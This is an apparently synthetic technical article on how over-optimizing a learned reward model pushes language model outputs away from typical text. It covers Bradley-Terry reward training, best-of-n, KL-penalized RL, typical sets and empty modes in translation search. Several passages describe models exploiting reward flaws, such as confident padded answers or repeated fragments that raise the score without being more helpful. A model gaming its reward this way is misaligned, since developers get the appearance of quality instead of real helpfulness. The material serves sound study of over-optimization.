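# Why pushing a learned reward to its maximum yields atypical outputs

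## Reward models, ways of maximizing them, and four meanings of "atypical"

A reward model is a neural network that gives a single number, the reward, to an answer to a prompt. Chatbot developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, so that the kind of answer people prefer gets a higher number, and then use it to steer a language model toward such answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers call the reward model's number the proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers care about, the judgement that a careful person or a much stronger model would give. They call that judgement the gold reward. Over-optimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

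Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples of what models produce at that stage. Some write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. Others repeat rare fragments of words that happen to raise the score. Both exploit the score, but no ordinary language model would write the repeated fragments, whereas the confident answers are fluent and may be widespread. We therefore need to define "atypical" before asking whether the maximum of a learned reward is atypical text.

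### The probability of a whole output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_0(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and the formula omits the prompt for brevity. The subscript 0 marks the base model, which is the language model before any reward optimization. The last token marks the end of the text.

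An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. An output of one hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each has probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. Because these products shrink so fast, people work with minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which adds up over tokens. It is about 2.4 for the short output and 69 for the long one. Nearly every long output, even an ordinary one, has a tiny absolute probability, so calling an output "improbable" is useful only as a comparison with what the base model usually produces.

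### How a reward model gets its numbers

Annotators find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out, and so the training data consist of pairs with a winner and a loser. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the chance that a judge picks $y$ over $y'$ at

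$$P(y\text{ beats }y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, while a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the observed choices as likely as possible by maximizing the average of $\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$ over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

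The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward of 9 alone does not mean an answer is good. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by measures such as its accuracy on held-out comparisons, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

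Even the differences between scores are based on human choices only where comparisons connect the outputs. *ResponseRank* (2025) illustrates this with a dataset in which annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. The network still scores both, but the difference between a poem's score and a piece of code's score isn't based on any human choice. The same is true for kinds of strings that no annotator saw. The network still outputs a score for gibberish, for example, but it has to extrapolate.

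### Three ways of maximizing

The mildest method is best-of-n, which draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes methods of this kind as leaving the base model fixed and using extra computation at generation time. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the base model generated, so an output with a one-in-a-million probability will rarely appear among a hundred draws, however high its reward.

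Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. For years, this algorithm was most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). Liu and colleagues note that a model trained on the reward alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty for distance from the base model. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves a model much further by this measure than best-of-n does.

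Direct search looks for the string with the highest reward, without using the base model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible single-token answer. There are too many longer answers to score them all, so for those they used an algorithm that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient of the reward to find promising swaps. For a prompt that asked for the best thing ever, a search starting from a row of x's found a string that ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Many of the other strings it found were also ungrammatical. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models differ in this respect from the language models that developers train with them, since nothing in the search favours fluent text.

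### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

The penalty in reinforcement learning is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) between the optimized model $\pi$ and the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence of the optimized model from the base model is the average, over the optimized model's outputs, of the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to each output. It is zero if the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Dropping outputs can increase the divergence only slightly. For example, if a model drops outputs that make up half of the base model's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Moving onto rare outputs increases it much more, because the divergence of a model that always produces the same output $y$ is $-\log\pi_0(y)$, which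 is large when $y$ is rare under the base model.

Training then aims at the highest value of

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where the number $\beta$ sets the price of distance. The optimum has a closed form, which *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calls the tilted distribution:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

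Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by $Z$ makes the total come to one. (Some papers, that one included, multiply the reward by β where this formula divides, so their large β is a small β here.)

A short proof, which *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states as an identity, goes as follows. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi_\beta$ and solve for the reward: $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into $J$. The base probabilities cancel, and what remains is

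$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

Real training only approximates the tilted optimum. To study the ideal case, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) skips training and reweights 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential factor. Best-of-n is related to tilting but not identical to it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that any model that stays within the same KL limit and achieves nearly the optimal reward must be close to the optimum, and uses this to show how close best-of-n comes.

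What happens when the penalty becomes very weak? Let $y^*$ be the output with the highest reward and $y$ any other. Then

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y^*)}=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y^*)}\;e^{-(r(y^*)-r(y))/\beta}$$

The first factor is fixed, while the second goes to zero as β does, however small the gap in reward. All the probability therefore moves to the output with the highest reward in the base model's support, which is the set of outputs it gives nonzero probability. If several outputs tie, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability at every step, so its support contains practically every string, and in the limit reinforcement learning would arrive at the same string that direct search is meant to find.

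Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that an unpenalized objective puts all probability on the top-scoring sequence even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and treat it as a separate problem from a faulty reward. They grant that one might want only the single best output for a translation or a summary. But they prefer to read the tilted distribution as an application of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence, which makes the base model's variety part of the target.

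### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of what an error in the reward adds. In the example, the base model can produce only three outputs. A and B each have probability 0.49, and C has probability 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which C scores highly, so the rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The worst and least probable output therefore has the highest reward, 0.02 above A's.

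On the base model's own samples this reward looks excellent. Its correlation with quality is 0.88. If one draws two different outputs at random, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because C is so seldom one of the two. The tilted distribution works out as follows:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
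| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.01 | 77% | under 0.1% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | under 0.1% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| limit at 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, the optimization moves probability from B to A, as intended. Average quality peaks at about 0.86, near β = 0.035. After that, B has almost no probability left, and the gains in reward come from replacing A with C. C becomes more probable than A when $0.02\,e^{0.02/\beta}$ exceeds 0.49, that is, when β falls below $0.02/\ln 24.5$, or about 0.006. By then average quality is already lower than it was without any optimization, although the reward rises all the way down the table.

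Even a lead of 0.02 can have a large effect when β is small. If these were Bradley–Terry scores, that lead would mean that judges pick C over A 50.5% of the time, which is odds of about 1.02 to 1. The tilt multiplies the base odds of C against A by the judges' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At β = 0.005 the power is 200, so the base odds are multiplied by nearly 55.

Best-of-n also favors C more as n grows. It selects C whenever C is among the draws, which happens with probability $1-0.98^n$. That is 8% for four draws, just over half for 35, and 87% for a hundred. With four draws the average quality is 0.84, well above the base model's. Direct search returns C immediately.

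If C is rarer, with a probability of one in a million, best-of-n needs about 700,000 draws for an even chance of producing it. But the threshold for β only drops from 0.006 to 0.0015, because it depends on the logarithm of C's probability. Rarity therefore protects well against best-of-n, much less against reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, and not at all against search.

### Four meanings of "atypical"

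The simplest sense of "atypical" is *improbable under the base model*. C is atypical in this sense because its minus log probability is 3.9, against 0.7 each for A and B. A model that always produced C would also have a KL divergence of 3.9 from the base model.

An output can also lie *outside the typical set*. This set contains the outputs whose negative log probability is close to the base model's entropy, which is the average negative log probability of the model's own samples. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) defines the set for collections of samples, and the same test works for one long text. An output fails the test if its probability is too low or too high. An empty or stock answer, for example, may be too probable. The paper cites earlier findings that the quality of a text rises with its probability only until its negative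 log probability is near the entropy of human writing, and then falls.

Text can also be atypical in the sense of being *unlike human text in countable features*, such as length, repetition or the frequency of some word. We can check this without a language model by comparing counts in the outputs with counts in a sample of human writing. Korbak and colleagues list repetition among the measures that earlier studies used to document collapse, along with perplexity (a rescaled log probability) and entropy. Often a count shows something only across many outputs, because a turn of phrase that is unremarkable in one answer is remarkable when ten thousand answers share it.

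Finally, an output may lie *outside the data on which the reward was trained*, where its score is extrapolated rather than based on human comparisons. This sense concerns the reward model, not the language model, but it is easy to confuse with improbability because the two often overlap. If annotators compare pairs drawn from the base model, C appears in about 4% of the pairs, and an output with a probability of one in a million appears in about two pairs per million. Annotators then rarely judge outputs that the base model rarely produces, so a KL penalty that keeps a model near its base also tends to keep it where the reward model has some training data. The overlap is only partial, though. A fluent and quite probable essay may belong to a genre that annotators never judged, and a dataset with answers from many different models may include strings that the base model would almost never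 write.

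## A biased coin: why the most probable sequence is not a typical one

A coin is the simplest way to see how an output can be too probable to be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times and records the results in order. The list is like a text of 100 tokens from a two-word vocabulary, and the coin takes the place of the base model.

The most probable list is all heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. Its probability is $0.9^{100}$, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any particular list with 90 heads and 10 tails has probability $0.9^{90}\times0.1^{10}$, which is about 3.5 billion times lower. But there are 17 trillion such lists and only one all-heads list.

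| Tails | Probability of each list | Number of lists | Probability of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | 1 | 0.000027 |
| 5 | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ | $7.5\times10^{7}$ | 0.034 |
| 10 | $7.6\times10^{-15}$ | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | 0.13 |
| 20 | $2.2\times10^{-24}$ | $5.4\times10^{20}$ | 0.0012 |
| 50 | $5.2\times10^{-53}$ | $1.0\times10^{29}$ | $5.2\times10^{-24}$ |
| 100 | $10^{-100}$ | 1 | $10^{-100}$ |

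The best bet on the exact sequence is all heads, even though the best bet on the number of heads is 90. *The Source Coding Theorem* (MacKay, 2003) includes fifteen random strings from a source with the same odds, and the rarer symbol appears between 7 and 16 times in each.

The effect depends on the number of tosses. A single toss gives all heads 90% of the time. At nine tosses, all heads and exactly one tail are equally likely, at 39% each, and with more tosses all heads is less likely than exactly one tail. If the coin is less biased, this happens after fewer tosses. In a 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistics, Bob Carpenter simulated a million runs of 100 trials with an 80% chance of success. The most successes in any run was 96.

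### Entropy and the typical set

The entropy of one toss, its average minus log probability, is

$$H=-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx0.325$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Information theorists mostly use base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A hundred independent tosses have a hundred times the entropy of one toss, or 32.5 nats.

The minus log probability of a list with $k$ tails is $10.5+2.2\,k$. Replacing a head with a tail divides the probability by nine, which adds $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A list with ten tails has a value of 32.5, which is exactly the entropy. The value is 10.5 for all heads and 230 for all tails.

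Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, define the typical set as the sequences $x$ of length $n$ for which

$$\left|-\frac1n\log p(x)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is a free choice. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and 100 tosses, the set contains the lists whose negative log-probability is between 12.5 and 52.5 nats, which are those with 1 to 19 tails. The all-heads list is just outside the set.

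### Why nearly all samples are typical

The proof uses only the mean and variance of $s_t$, the minus log probability of toss $t$, which is 0.105 for heads and 2.303 for tails. Its mean is $H$ by definition, and its variance is $\sigma^2=0.9\times0.1\times(\ln 9)^2\approx0.43$. Because the tosses are independent, the variances of the $s_t$ add, so the average of $n$ of them has mean $H$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$.

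Chebyshev's inequality limits how often any quantity can be far from its mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and every outcome more than $\varepsilon$ away contributes more than $\varepsilon^2$ to it. Such outcomes can therefore have a total probability of at most the variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For the coin,

$$P(x\text{ is not typical})\le\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

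At $\varepsilon=0.2$ the bound is 11% for 100 tosses and 0.1% for 10,000. It is loose (the true probability for 100 tosses is 0.2%), but it shows that the probability goes to zero as the sequence grows, for any tolerance, which is called the asymptotic equipartition property.

The all-heads sequence has a minus log probability per toss of 0.105 at every length. This is 0.22 below the entropy, so however long the sequence is, it stays outside the typical set for any tolerance smaller than 0.22. Its probability, $0.9^n$, shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows.

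The typical set is also small. Joudeh (2021) shows in *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* that it has at most $e^{n(H+\varepsilon)}$ members, because each has a probability of at least $e^{-n(H+\varepsilon)}$ and the probabilities cannot add up to more than one. For our 100 tosses, the typical set consists of the lists with 1 to 19 tails. These make up about one in seven billion of all possible lists but have 99.8% of the probability.

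The word "equipartition" is easy to misread, because sequences in the typical set can have very unequal probabilities, as MacKay warns. Cover and Thomas summarize the result as "Almost all events are almost equally surprising", which is right when surprise is measured by minus log probability per toss. But our typical set includes lists with 1 tail and lists with 19, and each list with 1 tail is $9^{18}$ (about $1.5\times10^{17}$) times as probable as each list with 19.

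Excluding the mode is partly a matter of convention. To build the smallest set that has, say, 99% of the probability, one starts with the most probable sequence and works down, so all heads goes in first. Cover and Thomas show that for long sequences this set and the typical set are almost the same size, to first order in the exponent. All heads adds 0.0027% to the probability of whichever set includes it. Under either definition, it can be called atypical because it has no tails, while nearly every sample has several.

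### The same effect in a bell curve

Counting lists works for coins and words. For continuous quantities, volume takes the place of the count. Take $d$ independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and treat them as a point in $d$-dimensional space. At distance $r$ from the centre, the probability density is

$$p(x)=(2\pi)^{-d/2}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

which is highest at the centre. But $r^2$ is a sum of $d$ squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. It therefore has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, and Chebyshev's inequality applies just as it did to the coin. The distance itself ends up close to $\sqrt d$, give or take about 0.7 however large $d$ is. Nearly all of the probability is in a thin shell, far from the point where the density peaks.

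Draws rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell grows as $r^{d-1}$, so in 256 dimensions a shell of the same thickness at twice the radius has $2^{255}$ times the volume. In a simulation of this case in Carpenter's case study for Stan, the median distance from the centre was 16.0, the square root of 256. The median log density was −363, compared with −235 at the centre, so the density at the centre is about $e^{128}$ times the density at a typical draw.

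Carpenter concludes from this that the average member of a population is an outlier, because hardly anyone is close to average in every respect. Similarly, every toss in the all-heads list has the more likely result, but getting that result a hundred times in a row is unusual.

### Two rewards for one coin

A reward of one point per head is highest for the list of all heads, which is also the mode of the base model and is, if anything, too predictable. A reward of one point per tail is highest for the list of all tails, which has probability $10^{-100}$. These two lists fall outside the typical set on opposite sides. The negative log-probability is 10.5 nats for all heads and 230 for all tails, while typical lists lie between 12.5 and 52.5.

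Neither reward contains a mistake. If someone wants tails, a list of all tails is the best one. An odd-looking maximum is therefore not enough to show that optimization has exploited an error in the reward. To show that, we would have to judge separately what the reward was supposed to measure.

The all-heads maximum is much easier to reach than the all-tails maximum. Best-of-n has an even chance of finding all heads after about 26,000 draws, but would need about $7\times10^{99}$ draws for all tails. A model that always produces all heads has a KL divergence of only 10.5 nats from the coin, compared with 230 nats for one that always produces all tails. A KL penalty therefore protects much less against collapse onto the most probable sequence than against drift toward improbable ones.

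Training with a penalty usually stops well short of either maximum, and the coin lets us work out exactly what happens on the way. The reward is a sum over tosses, so the exponential factor in the tilted distribution splits into one factor per toss, and the result is again a series of independent tosses with a different bias. If $\theta$ is the reward for one tail divided by β, the new chance of tails is

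$$q=\frac{0.1\,e^{\theta}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{\theta}}$$

At $\theta=\ln 9$ the two terms in the denominator are equal and the coin is fair. Its KL divergence from the old coin is

$$100\left(0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)\approx51\text{ nats}$$

The table shows this point together with others on both sides. The last three columns are in nats, for lists of 100 tosses.

| Tilt | Chance of tails | KL divergence from the old coin | Entropy of the new coin | Average minus log probability of new lists under the old coin |
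|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, in the limit | 0% | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| ln 9 per head | 1.2% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| none | 10% | 0 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 per tail | 23% | 7.3 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| ln 9 per tail | 50% | 51.1 | 69.3 | 120.4 |
| 2 ln 9 per tail | 90% | 175.8 | 32.5 | 208.3 |
| tails, in the limit | 100% | 230.3 | 0 | 230.3 |

In every row, the last column is the sum of the two before it, by the definition of KL divergence. The fair coin's lists average 120 nats under the old coin, far above the old typical range. They mostly have between 40 and 60 tails, and the old coin's chance of producing 40 or more was about 3 in $10^{15}$. Yet these lists are typical of the fair coin. An optimized model can therefore leave the base model's typical set completely while its samples are still typical of its own distribution and far from the maximum of the reward.

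Rewarding tails makes the lists more varied at first. The entropy rises from 32.5 nats to 69.3, when the coin is fair, and then falls. Rewarding heads lowers the entropy from the start. With a tilt of $\ln 9$ per head, 29% of all lists are exactly the all-heads list, yet the KL divergence is only 6.6 nats. A developer who monitored only KL divergence would probably consider this model safer than the one rewarded for tails.

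The fair coin also shows a weakness in the definition of the typical set. The definition uses only the probability of the whole list, and every list of 100 fair flips has the same probability, $2^{-100}$. All of them therefore count as typical, even 100 heads, which would be a strange result from a fair coin. A stricter version, called strong typicality, also requires each symbol to occur about as often as its probability suggests, which rules out all heads. For text, measures of length or repetition can serve the same purpose.

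### Typical is not the same as good

The coin argument implies that optimized outputs will be unlike the base model's. It doesn't establish whether they will be worse, which depends on what people wanted. Someone who wants tails gains from leaving the old typical set, and so does a developer who trains a language model to do something it seldom did before.

The mode can still be a reasonable choice in some cases. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, a study of machine translation, Eikema and Aziz (2020) accept that choosing it makes intuitive sense where a few outcomes have most of the probability. If a question has one short answer and the model is nearly sure of it, sampling would usually return the mode too. They object to choosing the mode when the probability is spread over a huge number of translations, so that even the most probable one is a rare event. They do not recommend returning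 a single random sample instead, and don't expect that to beat the mode. Like a typical list of coin tosses, such a sample represents its distribution fairly, but it may still contain a word that is a poor choice.

Some translation models give their highest probability to an empty translation. Eikema and Aziz point out that this doesn't mean the models underestimate how long translations are. In the same way, the coin's most probable list has 100 heads, even though the coin averages 90.

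### Sequences whose parts depend on each other

Text is not a series of independent tosses, since each word depends on the words before it. The proof used independence in only one place, though, to add up the variances. Without that step, let $S=-\log p(x)$ be the minus log probability of the whole sequence. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

$$P\left(\left|\frac{S}{n}-\frac{E[S]}{n}\right|>\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

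where $E[S]$, the average of $S$, is the entropy of the whole sequence. Samples still concentrate as long as the variance of $S$ grows more slowly than $n^2$.

The minus log probability per toss doesn't always settle near its average. Suppose someone secretly picks either the 90% coin or a fair one, with equal chances, and uses it for every toss. In a long list, the minus log probability per toss settles near 0.325 if they picked the biased coin and near 0.693 if they picked the fair one. The average over both is about 0.51, and almost no long list is close to that. A language model that may answer the same prompt with either a poem or a table of figures could behave similarly.

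Cover and Thomas prove concentration for dependent sequences when the vocabulary is finite and the process is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that a stretch of a given length has the same distribution wherever in the sequence it starts. Ergodic means, roughly, that one sufficiently long sequence shows the same averages as the whole distribution. Formally, any property that a sequence keeps when shifted must have probability 0 or 1. The secretly chosen coin is not ergodic, because "heads 90% of the time in the long run" is such a property and has probability one half.

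Under these conditions, the entropy rate replaces the entropy per toss. It is the limit of the entropy of the first $n$ symbols divided by $n$. By the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, $-\frac1n\log p(x)$ converges to this rate with probability one. Claude Shannon proved the independent case in 1948 and stated the result for stationary ergodic processes. Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman later proved the stationary ergodic case for finite vocabularies.

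The proof in Cover and Thomas splits the log probability of the sequence into one term per symbol, each conditioned on all the symbols before it. The law of large numbers does not apply directly to the average of these terms, because the context grows with each term. Cover and Thomas therefore compare it with two simpler averages, one that uses only the last $k$ symbols as context and one that uses an infinite past. The ergodic theorem, which extends the law of large numbers to stationary ergodic processes, gives the limits of both. In the long run, the original average must lie between these limits. As $k$ grows, the first limit approaches the second, so the original average converges to the second limit.

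A language model's vocabulary is finite, but the other two conditions are doubtful for text. A letter opens with a greeting and closes with a signature, so its statistics change from start to end. A text that starts out about whales also tends to stay about whales. The theorem describes the limit of long sequences, so by itself it gives no figure for a twenty-word translation.

There is a weaker result that needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity. Let $h_t$ be the entropy of the model's distribution for the next token, given the text so far. The difference between the sampled token's minus log probability and $h_t$ averages zero whatever came before. These differences are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add up, just as for the coin. If $v$ is an upper limit on the variance at one step, which exists because the vocabulary is finite, then

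$$P\left(\left|-\log p(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t\right|>n\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{v}{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A long sampled text is thus about as probable as we would expect from the model's uncertainty at each step. This holds even for the secretly chosen coin, because after some tosses the predictions for the next one reflect which coin it is. But the standard of comparison now depends on the text itself. A text that falls into a loop, where the model becomes almost certain of every next word, has step entropies close to zero and may pass as typical.

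Tokens within a text depend on one another, so for language models trained on a reward, Tan and colleagues apply Chebyshev's inequality to a large collection of independently sampled texts instead. Their result applies to the collection's average, and they prove nothing about any single text.

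## Exact search in machine translation: the best-scoring output is often empty

We can write down a biased coin's most probable sequence of flips without searching, but a translation model's most probable output is hard to find, and for years nobody had measured how often translation software missed it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a neural machine translation (NMT) model's most probable translation of every sentence in a standard test set. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was empty.

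Exact search maximizes a log probability, which we can treat as a reward. If $r(y)=\log\pi_0(y)$, the tilted distribution is proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}$, and as β goes to zero it puts all its probability on the mode. Because this reward isn't trained on human choices, anything odd about the maximum must come from the language model or from the decision to maximize.

### From beam search to exact search

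A translation model is a language model whose probabilities also depend on a source sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that with a typical vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems therefore approximate the mode with beam search, which builds translations from left to right. At each step, it extends every unfinished translation on its list by every token in the vocabulary and keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam width. A finished translation stays on the list while it is among the k most probable. The search stops when the most probable translation on the list is finished. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one.

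Suppose a model translates "The dog is asleep now" into German with a beam width of 2. For the first token, it gives "Der" a probability of 0.6, "Dieser" 0.2, and the end token, which would make the translation empty, 0.05. The beam keeps "Der" and "Dieser" and drops the end token. The search then returns "Der Hund schläft jetzt", which has a probability of 0.03. The empty translation was more probable, at 0.05, but beam search dropped it after comparing it with single words, whose probabilities shrink as the sentence grows.

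Exact search starts with the probability of the beam's result, here 0.03, as a bound. It then works depth first, following one beginning as far as it can before trying another. At each point it tries the end token first. In the example, it finds the empty translation immediately, which raises the bound to 0.05. The search then discards "Ein" and every sentence that starts with it. It follows "Der" (0.6) and "Der Hund" (0.3), but stops at "Der Hund schläft" because its probability, 0.045, is below the bound. When no beginning above the bound is left, the best finished translation is the mode.

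This is certain to be the maximum because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. No sentence that starts with "Ein" can have a probability above 0.04, so the search can safely drop them all. Dropping beginnings that fall below the bound also keeps the search manageable. Different beginnings of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and no more than 20 of them can reach a bound of 0.05. Real sentences have much lower bounds, so the search has to examine more beginnings. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, counted how many beginnings exact search had to examine in later translation models. About half of the sentences needed no more than 1,000, while some needed around 100,000.

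### The test on 2,169 sentences

Stahlberg and Byrne trained a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, to translate English into German, and ran it on 2,169 news sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one and penalizes translations that are too short.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
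|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

A search error occurs when the search misses the mode, and a model error occurs when the model gives a bad translation more probability than a good one. In this test, search errors hid model errors. Beam search with a beam of 10 never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on every sentence whose mode was empty. Those sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of the 57.7% search error rate. When the mode was not empty, beam search missed it only about one time in eight.

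A beam of 100 was ten times slower and still missed the model's highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. Wider beams made fewer search errors, but their BLEU scores fell because the translations became too short, a problem researchers call the beam search curse. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation models need "just the right amount of beam search errors", a conclusion they found highly unsatisfactory.

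Other network designs had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and for 41.2% with SliceNet, which uses convolutions. A larger Transformer from a competition entry had the best BLEU score with beam search, 31.7, and the fewest empty modes, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Empty modes were most common for long sentences. With the smaller Transformer, almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens had one.

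Forbidding empty translations does not remove the problem, because the model is biased toward short outputs in general and the empty one is just the extreme case. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, many of the highest-scoring translations were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

They also fixed the length completely, which made exact search so slow that they could report results for only 48.3% of the sentences. When they set the length to that of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU. When they used the length of the human translation, which a real system would not know, exact search scored 37.9. This suggests that the most probable translation of a given length is a good choice, and that the problem arises when the search compares translations of different lengths.

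Length normalization, a popular remedy, divides the log probability by the number of tokens. Adding a token can then raise the score as well as lower it, so Stahlberg and Byrne needed a separate bound for each length. On the same 48.3% of sentences, normalization brought the lengths back to normal and raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of 10. They regard the method as a heuristic that does not correct the model's error.

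### Why an empty translation scores so well

A short output has an advantage because its probability is a product of fewer factors. But a well-trained model should cancel that advantage by making the end token extremely improbable at the start of a sentence. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, asked why this doesn't happen, given that their training data contained no empty translations. They used a beam of 512 instead of exact search on 200 sentences per language pair, and got empty outputs for about half of the sentences translated between English and German.

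Label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence, partly explains this. It trains the model to give the correct next token a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%, and to spread the rest over the vocabulary. For German to English, smoothing lowered the human translation's average log probability per token from −0.40 to −0.51, which takes a 20-token sentence from −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation's average fell only from −8.94 to −9.41, so smoothing puts it ahead of the human translation at that length. On these averages, the empty translation overtakes the human one at about 22 tokens without smoothing and about 18 with it, which fits the finding that long sentences are affected most.

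However, turning smoothing off reduced the empty outputs only from 52.5% to 43%. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the end token. Every training sentence ends with the same token, and the network scores that token at each position by comparing its current internal state with one fixed vector. As a result, the network assigns some probability to ending at positions where no training sentence ended. It assigns more when the length of a translation is hard to predict from the source. For English to German without smoothing, they kept only the training pairs with the most common target lengths for each source length. Keeping 75% of the lengths reduced the share of empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping half reduced it to 1%.

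They then gave the model a different end token for each sentence length. With smoothing on, the share of empty outputs in German-to-English translation fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The translations were still about a quarter shorter than the human ones, so the change removed only part of the bias toward short outputs.

In *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, Peters and Martins (2021) replaced softmax, the usual function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, with entmax. Unlike softmax, entmax can assign a probability of exactly zero. They counted how often the empty translation was more probable than the result of beam search. For German to English without label smoothing, the share fell from 8.1% with softmax to 0.5% with entmax. *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) reports a larger difference for English to German, 29.8% with softmax and 0.2% with entmax.

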